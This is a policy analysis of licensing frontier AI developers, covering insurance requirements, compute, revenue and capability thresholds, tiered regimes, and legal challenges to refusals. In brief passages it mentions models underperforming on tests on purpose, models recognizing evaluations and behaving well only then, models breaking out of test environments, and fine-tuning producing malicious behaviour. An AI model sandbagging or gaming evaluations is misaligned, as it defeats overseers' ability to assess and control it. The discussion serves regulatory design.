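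*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that the comparison is limited because a reactor accident happens in one known place, while a defect in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

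The pool also depends on having many members. Six AI developers would each have to promise $2.5 billion to match the size of the nuclear industry's pool. A disaster big enough to draw on the pool might frighten investors away from the whole industry, so developers could lose access to money just when they had to pay.

### Rocket launches: insurance up to a calculated loss

The FAA licenses commercial rocket launches and sets a separate insurance requirement for each licensee. The eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* bars licensees from launching until they show that they meet it. The amount depends on the "maximum probable loss", the greatest loss the FAA reasonably expects the launch to cause.

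The FAA treats a loss as one it "reasonably expects" if the probability is at least 1 in 10 million for harm to people unconnected with the launch, or 1 in 100,000 for losses to the government's own property and personnel. The law caps the insurance a company must buy at $500 million for outsiders' claims and $100 million for government property, or less if the world market doesn't offer that much at a reasonable cost. The rules provide for the federal government to pay outsiders' claims above the company's insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars.

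To find the maximum probable loss, the FAA simulates launch failures, estimates how many people each would kill or injure, and values each casualty at $3 million. The result is often around $100 million, according to *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), a report by an FAA advisory committee from the aerospace and aviation industries.

The FAA set the cutoff at 1 in 10 million because, as it explained in 1996, a cutoff of 1 in 1 million would have excluded every loss to outsiders, and companies would have needed no insurance against such losses. The agency didn't think Congress had intended that. It did not derive the number from insurance data. The committee now wants 1 in 1 million, pointing out that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no outsider. The committee's members include companies that would pay lower premiums under that cutoff.

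The launch rules also protect victims from disputes between the company and its insurer. The insurer must pay even if the company has broken the terms of the policy or stopped paying premiums. An AI license could require the same, so that people hurt by a model would still be paid if the developer had lied to its insurer about testing. The drawback is that the insurer could no longer threaten to refuse a claim, and would have to inspect the developer more carefully before selling the policy.

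An AI license would need insurance that lasts much longer than the cover required for an orbital launch. That cover can end within about a month of the launch, but stolen model weights could cause harm years after the developer has retired the model.

### The launch method applied to an AI model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency uses the FAA's method for Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer. The agency starts with a scenario in which attackers use Larkmoor's new model to shut down part of a power grid in winter. The outage kills 80 people and destroys property worth $160 million. At $3 million per death, the total loss is $400 million. Experts put the chance of this at 3 in 10 million during a year of service. They also consider a ransomware attack on a hospital, which would cost $20 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

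Both scenarios pass the cutoff of 1 in 10 million, and the larger loss determines the requirement. Larkmoor must therefore have $400 million of cover. The table shows what happens if the experts change only their estimate for the grid attack.

| Yearly chance of the grid attack | Does it count? | Required cover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1 million | Yes | $400 million |
| 3 in 10 million | Yes | $400 million |
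| 3 in 100 million | No | $20 million |

Raising the estimated probability of the grid attack tenfold doesn't change the required cover. Lowering it tenfold removes the attack from the calculation and reduces the required cover by 95 percent. The probability only determines whether a loss is counted, so an error in the estimate matters only if it moves the loss across the cutoff.

People who worry about AI catastrophes usually have much higher probabilities in mind. If the experts saw a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, the legal cap would limit the required cover to $500 million, a twentieth of the damage. The requirement would stay the same even if their estimate were wrong by a factor of 1,000. With the FAA's cutoff, the agency might therefore require $500 million in cover from every frontier developer, which it could do without any evaluation.

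The agency could use a cutoff of 1 in 2,000 to distinguish riskier models from safer ones. The $10 billion disaster would then count if the experts put its probability at 1 in 1,000 but not if they put it at 1 in 10,000, so the amount required would again depend almost entirely on their estimate.

Launch engineers can calculate where debris will fall and look up how many people live there. An evaluation of Larkmoor's model can show whether it helps attackers, but someone must still estimate how many people will try, how many will succeed and how much damage they will do. Very small probabilities are also hard to confirm by testing. Even for an event they can test for repeatedly, such as the model answering a forbidden request, testers would need about 30 million independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10 million.

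### What insurers were willing to sell

OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, which would not have been enough for Larkmoor's grid attack. Allen writes that specialist AI insurers offer each customer at most $25 million to $50 million. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company warned in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

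Insurers have been removing cover for AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, an optional exclusion for generative AI took effect in the standard general liability wording that many American insurers use. The law firm Jones Day (2026) told policyholders that many insurers might adopt it. By September, more than 60 insurance groups had filed to use AI exclusions, according to Allen. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, drafted an exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might have no cover for a lawsuit that merely mentions AI.

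Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply the one it filed. A lawyer told Insurance Journal that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026.

Fenwick, another law firm, warns that insurers are narrowing cover through revised definitions as well as explicit exclusions, and that there may be no single policy that covers everything. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, security officers were advised to check how their policies define "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the policy might not cover what an AI agent does on its own. An examiner would therefore have to read a policy's definitions as closely as its exclusions.

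The catastrophes that licensing is supposed to address are the hardest to insure. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says it is almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Insurers are also deterred by the possibility that many customers will have losses at once. They can cover house fires only because few customers have one in the same year.

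Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars whom Allen cites, think such worries will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies pay some AI claims, and the two scholars expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and a licensing agency would need insurers to offer large amounts of cover much sooner.

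### Proposals to make insurance compulsory

Trout recommended compulsory insurance, modeled on that for nuclear power, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for it. Trout's 2025 proposal would require a few frontier developers to each buy at least about $2 billion of insurance covering only catastrophes. The policy could not exclude chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or attacks on critical infrastructure, and the insurer would need a strong financial rating.

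The main purpose of requiring insurance is to reduce harm, with compensation as a second benefit. According to LawAI, insurers act as private regulators because they profit when their customers cause fewer losses. Nuclear plant insurers, for instance, employ engineers, inspect reactors and adjust premiums based on what they find. Trout thinks an insurer with $2 billion at stake would study AI catastrophes in advance. If the law required only $100 million of coverage for a broad range of harms, insurers would mostly wait for claims and set premiums based on those.

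Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the insured amount. They would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Trout therefore wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. If the developers don't, the government could force insurers to provide the cover together. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

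A mutual's members would know the technology and have a reason to watch each other, since all of them would pay for one member's carelessness. But they would also share an interest in low premiums and lenient inspections. The required financial rating might limit this, because rating agencies would object if the mutual held too little money for its risks.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance for lessons about AI, doubt that insurers would make developers safer. Cyber insurers competed on price, checked customers' security superficially and paid ransoms that may have encouraged more attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff also expect that insurers will have trouble telling careful AI companies from careless ones. Trout agrees that this is hard but says an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that lacks particular safeguards, and can charge more to companies that operate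 on a larger scale. Charging by scale would discourage rapid expansion but wouldn't reward careful work.

### How much, and from whom?

No requirement would cover the worst cases. Trout estimates that even the largest companies cannot buy more than about $20 billion of insurance in total. A pandemic could cost far more than that, and more than any developer owns. Governments could add coverage of their own, as they do for rocket launches, and AI Frontiers, an online publication, describes proposals to use catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme risks to investors. The case for the requirement is stronger for smaller disasters. If Larkmoor's model caused the $400 million grid attack, whether the victims received any compensation could depend on whether Larkmoor had insurance.

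A fixed sum burdens small companies most. At Trout's prices, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, which is 30 to 50 percent of Larkmoor's revenue if it earned $100 million, but at most 0.1 percent for a company earning $50 billion. Exempting small developers would remove that burden, but it would leave victims unprotected where they are most likely to need cover. Large companies are more likely to be able to pay damages themselves, and Trout doubts that a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. The nuclear pool has a similar size threshold, assessing equal shares on reactors of 100 megawatts and above (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

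Large companies could avoid most of the expense if the agency accepted other proof that they can pay. The launch rules allow alternatives to insurance, and many technology companies have a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. A captive with enough safe assets would protect victims as well as an ordinary policy. But a captive is controlled by its parent, so Trout would not accept one. Congress would have to decide whether it wants only to make the money available or also wants an outsider with a financial reason to inspect the developer.

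A sum that varies with risk would be fairer to a small company with a harmless model, but the agency would have to estimate the probability and size of losses, relying heavily on evaluations. Insurers would need the same evidence if they set the price instead. According to Allen, a June 2026 analysis by the insurance broker Gallagher Re found that insurers could not properly assess frontier models because developers restricted access and public tests had become too easy. Insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A license could give them access to the model and its evaluation report, but they would still have to judge how far to trust the results.

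## Should all licensees meet the same requirements, or should they rise with capability?

Fixed requirements for insurance, guards, auditors and independent directors would burden small developers most. Congress could accept this and set the same conditions for every licensee, or it could create tiers with conditions that become stricter as the danger grows.

Even a uniform regime needs a threshold to determine who needs a license. A tiered regime needs more thresholds, and someone has to decide which tier each developer belongs in.

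### What each design has going for it

Uniform conditions are simple because the agency writes one list, inspectors learn it, and a developer knows what it must build before it starts training. Once a company needs a license, it gains nothing by making itself look smaller or its model look weaker. Tiers give a developer near a boundary a reason to stop a training run just short of it, move spending into another company, or let a model do badly on a test.

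Requirements for all licensees are hard to set at the right level. If everyone must meet the third of RAND's five security levels and carry $500 million of insurance, most start-ups will have to give up or sell themselves to a bigger company. But requirements that a start-up can easily afford will leave the models most worth stealing poorly guarded.

Tiered requirements leave room for new competitors and let the agency send its few inspectors where they matter most. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". But it imposes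 its heavier duties on companies with high revenue, which is not a measure of risk.

### The thresholds in current laws and bills

None of the laws in the table requires a license. They use thresholds to decide who must publish safety information, report incidents or undergo audits, but a licensing law could use the same thresholds.

| Law or bill | Who or what it covers | Who has heavier duties |
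|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, which the law presumes to pose "systemic risk" |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | No separate class |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
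| New York, RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | As in California | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

FRONTIER adds up revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. The figures come from the July text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, and the revision that Trahan announced in November may change them. Companies in each class also have the duties of the classes below it. Probably about five companies count as very large.

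Politics affected some of these numbers. SB 53 originally set its revenue threshold at $100 million. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that answered opponents' concerns.

### Training compute

LawAI calls compute thresholds an excellent initial filter. But 10^26 operations cost less every year, and developers get more out of them.

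*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. It also reports that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, a leading model of early 2025, on just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. As the price falls, more companies will cross the threshold, including some whose models are far from the frontier.

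Better methods have the opposite effect, because they let dangerous models stay below the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training the model underlying R1 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Later that year, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5.

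Critics of SB 1047 argued that a fixed threshold could end up covering routine development while missing smaller models with worrying abilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, also lists distillation among the techniques that could make such thresholds obsolete.

Compute is still a reasonable guide to which companies are at the frontier, because a company with good methods gets further with more chips. It is a worse guide to which models are dangerous. A legislature has to raise the compute threshold as training gets cheaper if it wants to cover only the leading companies, but lower it if it wants to cover every model able to help make a biological weapon, since building such a model takes less compute each year.

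FRONTIER would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and would require a review at least every two years. The Under Secretary would have to aim for thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. But if efficient methods produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could lower the compute threshold to cover it.

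According to BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

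### Revenue and research spending

Revenue is easy to audit, and a revenue threshold protects small businesses, but it takes effect late. If a California developer's sales rise sharply in February, the developer stays in the class with lighter requirements until the following January, however dangerous its model is.

A well-funded laboratory may have no revenue. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had sold anything. ArcaMax reports that the June 2026 draft that preceded FRONTIER defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory like Safe Superintelligence would have escaped the heavier duties for large developers.

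FRONTIER improves on the draft by adding a spending test, which counts spending regardless of how a company accounts for it. But a developer has to pass both tests to be "large". A laboratory that had spent $9 billion on research and earned $40 million would be in the lowest class, alongside start-ups. It would have to report on its models and incidents, but not publish a safety framework or undergo an annual audit. Congress could fix this by replacing "both" with "either".

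Spending reflects a developer's ambitions better than revenue does, and it is harder to change quickly. But a spending threshold misses any developer who achieves a lot with little money. FRONTIER's definition also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company that hires more safety testers moves slightly closer to the stricter class.

### Measured capability

A capability threshold is based on the danger the law is meant to address, such as a model giving a non-expert real help with a biological weapon. It doesn't become obsolete when chips get cheaper or training methods improve.

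However, someone has to test a model to find out whether it crosses the capability threshold, so the duty to test must also cover models that turn out to fall below it. The results are also available only after training, and a developer that fears the stricter conditions above the threshold has a reason to test less thoroughly.

### Four developers

Four hypothetical developers illustrate the question. A rich laboratory spent heavily on a model that turned out weak. A start-up used clever methods to build a model that gives real help to people attacking power grids. A third company, the copier, bought access to a leading model and used millions of its answers to train a small model that is nearly as capable. A university trained a modest research model on a public computing cluster.

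| | Rich laboratory | Start-up | Copier | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Yearly revenue | $2 billion | $5 million | $30 million | $4 billion |
| AI spending over three years | $3 billion | $90 million | $15 million | $40 million |
| Dangerous capability | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Does the trigger cover it?** | | | | |
| Compute above 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
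| Compute above 10^26 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yes | No | No | No |
| California's and New York's heavier class | Yes | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER | Yes, as "large" | No | No | No |
| Measured capability | No | Yes | Yes | No |

California, New York and FRONTIER would all cover the rich laboratory, whose model is harmless, and miss both dangerous models. The example exaggerates the problem, since most companies that spend $3 billion get a strong model. But the copier is realistic, since American security agencies have warned about distillation.

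New York's earlier definition of a frontier model included certain distilled models if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The copier's model could have met that definition at 2024 prices. But the duties applied only to "large developers", which had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, so the copier would still have been exempt. The final law uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Neither that definition nor FRONTIER's has a clause on distillation.

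A university's revenue comes from tuition, grants and perhaps a hospital, not AI, but this doesn't matter as long as the law also has a compute threshold. Suppose, though, that its chemists download an open model that a company used 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and adapt it slightly for their own work. FRONTIER counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a literal reading could make the university a frontier developer. The same might happen to a small business that adapts an open model. New York avoids some of these cases by exempting academic research, as MultiState notes. An exemption is easy to administer, but a university's model can be dangerous too, and a campus may be easier for thieves to enter than a company's data center.

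Capability is the only trigger in the table that picks out the two dangerous models, but this works only if somebody has already tested all four. Without a duty to test, the agency might hear about the start-up's model only after an attack.

These developers would fare no better under a uniform license. If everyone above 10^25 operations needed strong security and $500 million of insurance, the rich laboratory would pay for protection that its model doesn't need. At the prices Trout reports, the start-up would owe at least $30 million a year in premiums, six times its revenue. The agency could apply these rules without evaluating either model, but the copier would still need no license.

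### Hazards that come with a label

Regulators of nuclear material and biological laboratories have run tiered systems for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts nuclear material that could be used in weapons into three categories. Two kilograms of plutonium put a site in the strictest category, while a hundred grams put it in the least strict. An inspector can determine the category by weighing the material and measuring its composition. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb takes, and that amount doesn't change over time.

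Biological laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Students handle harmless strains of *E. coli* at level 1, while scientists who study Ebola wear sealed suits with their own air supply at level 4. Doctors have seen what these organisms do to people, so a laboratory can usually look up the precautions before its sample arrives.

Legislators hoped to use training compute to gauge how dangerous an AI model is, as regulators use weight for plutonium, but the amount of compute needed to make a dangerous model keeps falling. An agency that wants its license tiers to match the danger therefore has to evaluate the models themselves, and evaluate them again when developers or customers modify them.

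Biologists sometimes face an organism that nobody has classified. When the virus that causes COVID-19 appeared in early 2020, the CDC advised laboratories to grow it only at biosafety level 3, partly because it resembled known viruses. Anthropic similarly applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed the stricter safeguards. Both organizations chose a cautious class first and refined it as evidence came in.

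### A fixed minimum with added tiers

A license can combine a uniform minimum with tiers above it. The EU AI Act has some features of this design. Every developer of a general-purpose model has basic duties, though open models are exempt from some of them. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk and adds duties on evaluation, security and incident reporting. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can extend the added duties to a model below the threshold based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. LawAI likewise recommends combining compute thresholds with tiers, exemptions and capability evaluations.

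An American licensing agency could proceed as follows:

1. Everyone who trains a general-purpose model above a low threshold, such as 10^25 operations, gets a basic license. It requires moderate security, incident reports and a short set of standard screening tests.
2. Before a large training run, the agency assigns the developer to a provisional tier, based on planned compute and a forecast of the model's abilities.
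3. After training, full evaluations confirm the tier or change it.
4. The agency can require a license for a model below the threshold if it has evidence that the model is dangerous.

The rich laboratory would start in a strict tier and move down once tests showed that its model was weak. The start-up would begin with a basic license and probably move up after the screening tests, when it would need money for better security or a partner with a secure data center. The university would need no license for its own model. The copier would need a license only if somebody told the agency about its model, and the company whose model it copied would have a reason to report it.

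The tier a model starts in affects how its developer will want to test it. If models start in a strict tier and good results move them down, a developer that tests carelessly stays under strict conditions. But developers then have a reason to run tests that look thorough and give reassuring results, so the agency has to watch for models that underperform on purpose. If models start in a lenient tier and only bad results move them up, a developer does best by learning as little as possible. Starting strict is safer, but developers of harmless models have to pay for precautions until the tests are finished, and a small company may not be able to wait.

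The minimum also limits the damage when an evaluation is wrong. If testers miss the start-up's dangerous capability and leave it with a basic license, it would still have to keep its weights under moderate security and report incidents, and those reports might reveal the mistake. Raising the minimum reduces the harm a missed capability can do, but it also means fewer start-ups can afford a license.

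## How much discretion would the agency have, and how could a refused developer challenge it?

An agency that evaluates models and sorts developers into tiers will make mistakes, and some of those mistakes will keep harmless models off the market. Suppose Congress enacts a licensing law, and the agency refuses to license a new model from Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer, because it thinks the model would help people attack power grids. Larkmoor thinks the agency misread the test results. How Larkmoor can challenge the refusal depends on the licensing law, the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which supplies the rules where the licensing law does not.

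### From refusal to court

Under the APA, an agency must decide an application within a reasonable time, but the act doesn't specify a number of days. If the agency refuses, it must promptly tell the applicant and briefly state its grounds. A court can order an agency to stop delaying, but judges are reluctant to do so while officials are still working through difficult evidence. Unless Congress set a deadline, the agency could keep Larkmoor's model off the market for a long time without ever refusing a license.

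Larkmoor might get only a limited hearing. An agency has to hold a trial-like hearing, with witnesses and cross-examination, only if another statute requires a decision "on the record" after a hearing. Even then, the agency can take the evidence for a first license in writing if that doesn't harm any party's case. Test logs and expert reports are easy to submit in writing, but Larkmoor's lawyers would want to question the people who got the alarming result.

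Many agencies let a refused applicant appeal to a board or to the agency's head. Larkmoor could skip that appeal and go straight to court unless the statute or the agency's rules required it. The judge would review the agency's file to see whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", rather than decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. As Mark and Scher explain, the Supreme Court defined those words in *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety. A decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to pass as expert judgment.

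Larkmoor would have a good case if the agency had tested the wrong version of the model or ignored results showing that the safeguards blocked the attacks. Its case would be poor if two competent teams had disagreed and the agency had explained why it believed the more worried team. In another 1983 case, about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

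If Larkmoor won, the court would usually send the application back to the agency instead of granting the license. The agency could then refuse again for better reasons, and by the time it decided, Larkmoor might have a newer model to sell.

### Before the agency takes a license away

A company that already holds a license has more protection. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, the APA requires it to describe the problem in writing and give the licensee a chance to show that it complies or to fix what is wrong. The agency can skip these steps if the violation was willful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

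Under the general rule, the agency could not move against Larkmoor's license until it had sent a letter and given the company time to close the former employees' accounts that could open its weights folder. To suspend the license immediately, the agency would have to explain why the danger of theft required faster action, or show that managers knew about the accounts and left them open. "Public interest" is such a broad phrase that an agency regulating catastrophic risks could invoke it almost every time.

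The Constitution also limits how the government may take away a license. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia scheme under which the state suspended uninsured drivers' licenses after an accident without first considering whether they might be at fault. Mark and Scher conclude that an AI company might be entitled to a hearing before it loses its license. They expect courts to make an exception for emergencies, as the Supreme Court did in 1908 when it let Chicago seize spoiled food without a hearing.

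An applicant has a weaker constitutional claim than a licensee, because it has to show that the law entitles it to the license. Mark and Scher therefore suggest that licenses should expire unless renewed, so that no developer acquires a permanent entitlement. But the APA keeps an existing license in force while the agency considers a timely application for renewal. Unless Congress wrote a different rule for AI, the agency could not end a license by failing to act on the application.

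### "Unreasonable risk" or a checklist

Larkmoor's chances in court also depend on what the statute requires the agency to decide. Congress could require the agency to refuse any model that poses an "unreasonable risk". Congress could instead write a checklist, under which a developer gets the license if it passes a named security audit, carries a stated amount of insurance and keeps its model's scores below fixed limits on a list of tests.

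With the checklist, Larkmoor would know what to do before it spent money on training. If the agency refused anyway, a judge could compare the file with the list. But the agency would have to license a model that passed every item, even if it was dangerous in a way nobody had listed.

A broad standard lets the agency respond to dangers that Congress didn't foresee, but it also lets officials refuse a company for reasons they would not put in writing. Vague wording does not always help the agency in court, however. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products under a law on chemicals that present an "unreasonable risk". Two years later, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. A licensing agency with only a few weeks of evidence about a new model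 might also fail to satisfy a court, although the asbestos law required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule, and a licensing law might not.

The agency could start with a broad standard and turn it into a checklist by making rules, but that process is slow. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a significant rule can take up to 90 days before the agency proposes it and another 90 before it becomes final, with 30 to 60 days for public comment in between. That can add up to seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. They want Congress to exempt the agency from both White House review and public comment. The exemption would keep the tests current, but it would also remove outsiders' main opportunity to point out a bad test before the agency uses it to refuse a developer.

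Structural criteria are easier to put on a checklist and to review in court. A judge can find out whether Larkmoor had an insurance policy or whether its board committee met, but she will mostly defer to the agency on whether a model adds significantly to an attacker's abilities. So in practice the agency has the most discretion over the part of the license that rests on evaluations.

### What recent Supreme Court decisions would mean

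No existing agency could create a licensing regime on its own. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to settle a question of vast economic or political significance. Mark and Scher are certain the doctrine would apply to AI, which attracted more than $100 billion in private investment in 2024. They consider the Defense Production Act a poor basis for licensing because Congress meant it to secure supplies, not to restrict products. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* also predicts that courts would block any mandatory permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. An explicit licensing law would solve most of this problem. Congress would still be wise to name internal use and the publication of weights in the law, since a developer could argue that a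 power over "release" does not cover them.

For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what the statute means. If the law requires a license for each "new model" and Larkmoor retrains an old one, the court will decide whether the result is new, and the agency's technical staff can only try to persuade it. Under the decision, Congress may still leave a choice to an agency, for example by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". A court then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Congress could therefore give an AI agency much of this discretion by saying so in the statute.

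In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused a hedge fund manager of fraud, tried the case before its own judge and fined him $300,000. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury trial. An AI agency that wanted to fine Larkmoor for lying about its tests would therefore probably have to sue in federal court, which could take years. The decision did not concern the refusal or suspension of licenses, so an agency that finds fines slow may come to rely on suspensions, even where a fine would have been enough.

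In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed an existing licensing system with a vague standard. A company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must show that this would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA had suggested in its guidance that companies might not need long-term studies. It then refused applications for flavored e-cigarette liquids, largely because the applicants lacked strong evidence that these helped smokers more than tobacco-flavored ones. The companies argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied.

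The Court unanimously found the refusals consistent enough with the guidance. It added that an agency may change its position if it admits the change, gives good reasons and considers the people who relied on the old one. The justices left the lower court to decide whether it mattered that the FDA had called marketing plans critical and then not looked at them.

This helps an AI agency, whose tests will go out of date quickly. Suppose it tells developers that a certain evaluation is enough, then learns that models can recognize the evaluation and behave well only during it. The agency could demand better evidence from Larkmoor, as long as it explained why. Larkmoor would have spent months preparing evidence that was no longer enough, and would have little chance of overturning a refusal.

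### Is a license a restraint on speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. Whether an AI license is such a law depends on what counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which instruct a machine and are unreadable to humans. They think the amendment also protects text that a person produces with a model, much as it protects what she writes with any other tool. The Supreme Court had not ruled on any of these questions when they wrote in September 2025.

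The nearest precedent is a challenge to encryption export rules that Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, brought in the 1990s. The rules required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program. In 1999, a federal appeals panel agreed that source code written for people to read was speech, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion and denied applicants access to the courts. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding, but a developer that wanted to publish its model's weights would certainly cite it.

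If a court did treat an AI license as a restraint on speech, the agency would have to offer the safeguards associated with *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made cinemas submit films to censors. Mark and Scher list four:

- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal.

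The last of these does not fit easily with approval regulation, whose purpose is to make the developer show that its product is safe. One solution is that Larkmoor would supply the evidence and the agency would have to defend a refusal in court. But if the evidence were evenly balanced, the government would lose and the model would go on sale. "Unreasonable risk" might also fail the requirement of clear standards.

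The government's best reply is that it is regulating what models do, regardless of who is speaking or what they say. The Supreme Court doesn't require the *Freedman* safeguards for content-neutral rules, such as a permit requirement for large gatherings in a park. Courts have also upheld rules on software, including files for 3D-printing guns, because of what the software does. A test of whether a model can break out of its test environment fits this argument well.

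A test of whether a model explains how to make a biological weapon is content-based, because the tester has to read the answer and object to what it says. The rule would have to meet strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher think it could. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups even though the help in that case was advice on law and peacemaking. The Court did not require the government to prove that an attack was near. The risk from biological weapons resembles that case more closely than the risk of losing control over an AI system, which some judges may find too speculative.

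Mark and Scher also address the objection that safety requirements could change models' answers on other subjects. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, and some studies find that safety training worsens models' political slant. Mark and Scher reply that the requirements are meant to prevent dangerous conduct, and that a better understanding of training should reduce the side effects. The first point is persuasive, but the second depends on unfinished research. The agency would be safer telling developers which dangers to prevent and leaving the training to them.

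### The national security route

The Commerce Department avoided nearly all of these rules when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, because it used export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the APA, so a developer has no right under the APA to be given reasons, to fix a problem before losing its license, or to ask a court whether the decision was arbitrary. Congress wanted officials to be able to act quickly and secretly in foreign affairs, and was probably thinking more of weapons parts and machine tools than of a service with millions of American users.

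Any appeal by Anthropic within the Commerce Department would normally have gone to Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs the bureau that administers the controls. In court, the company could have argued that the department had plainly exceeded its powers under the statute, a claim judges rarely accept, or that it had violated the Constitution.

The constitutional claim had some support. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic could have asked for the same access and chance to respond, but the government would have answered that nobody has a right to export. The controls also ended after 18 days, and most courts would not have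 ruled that quickly except on an urgent request.

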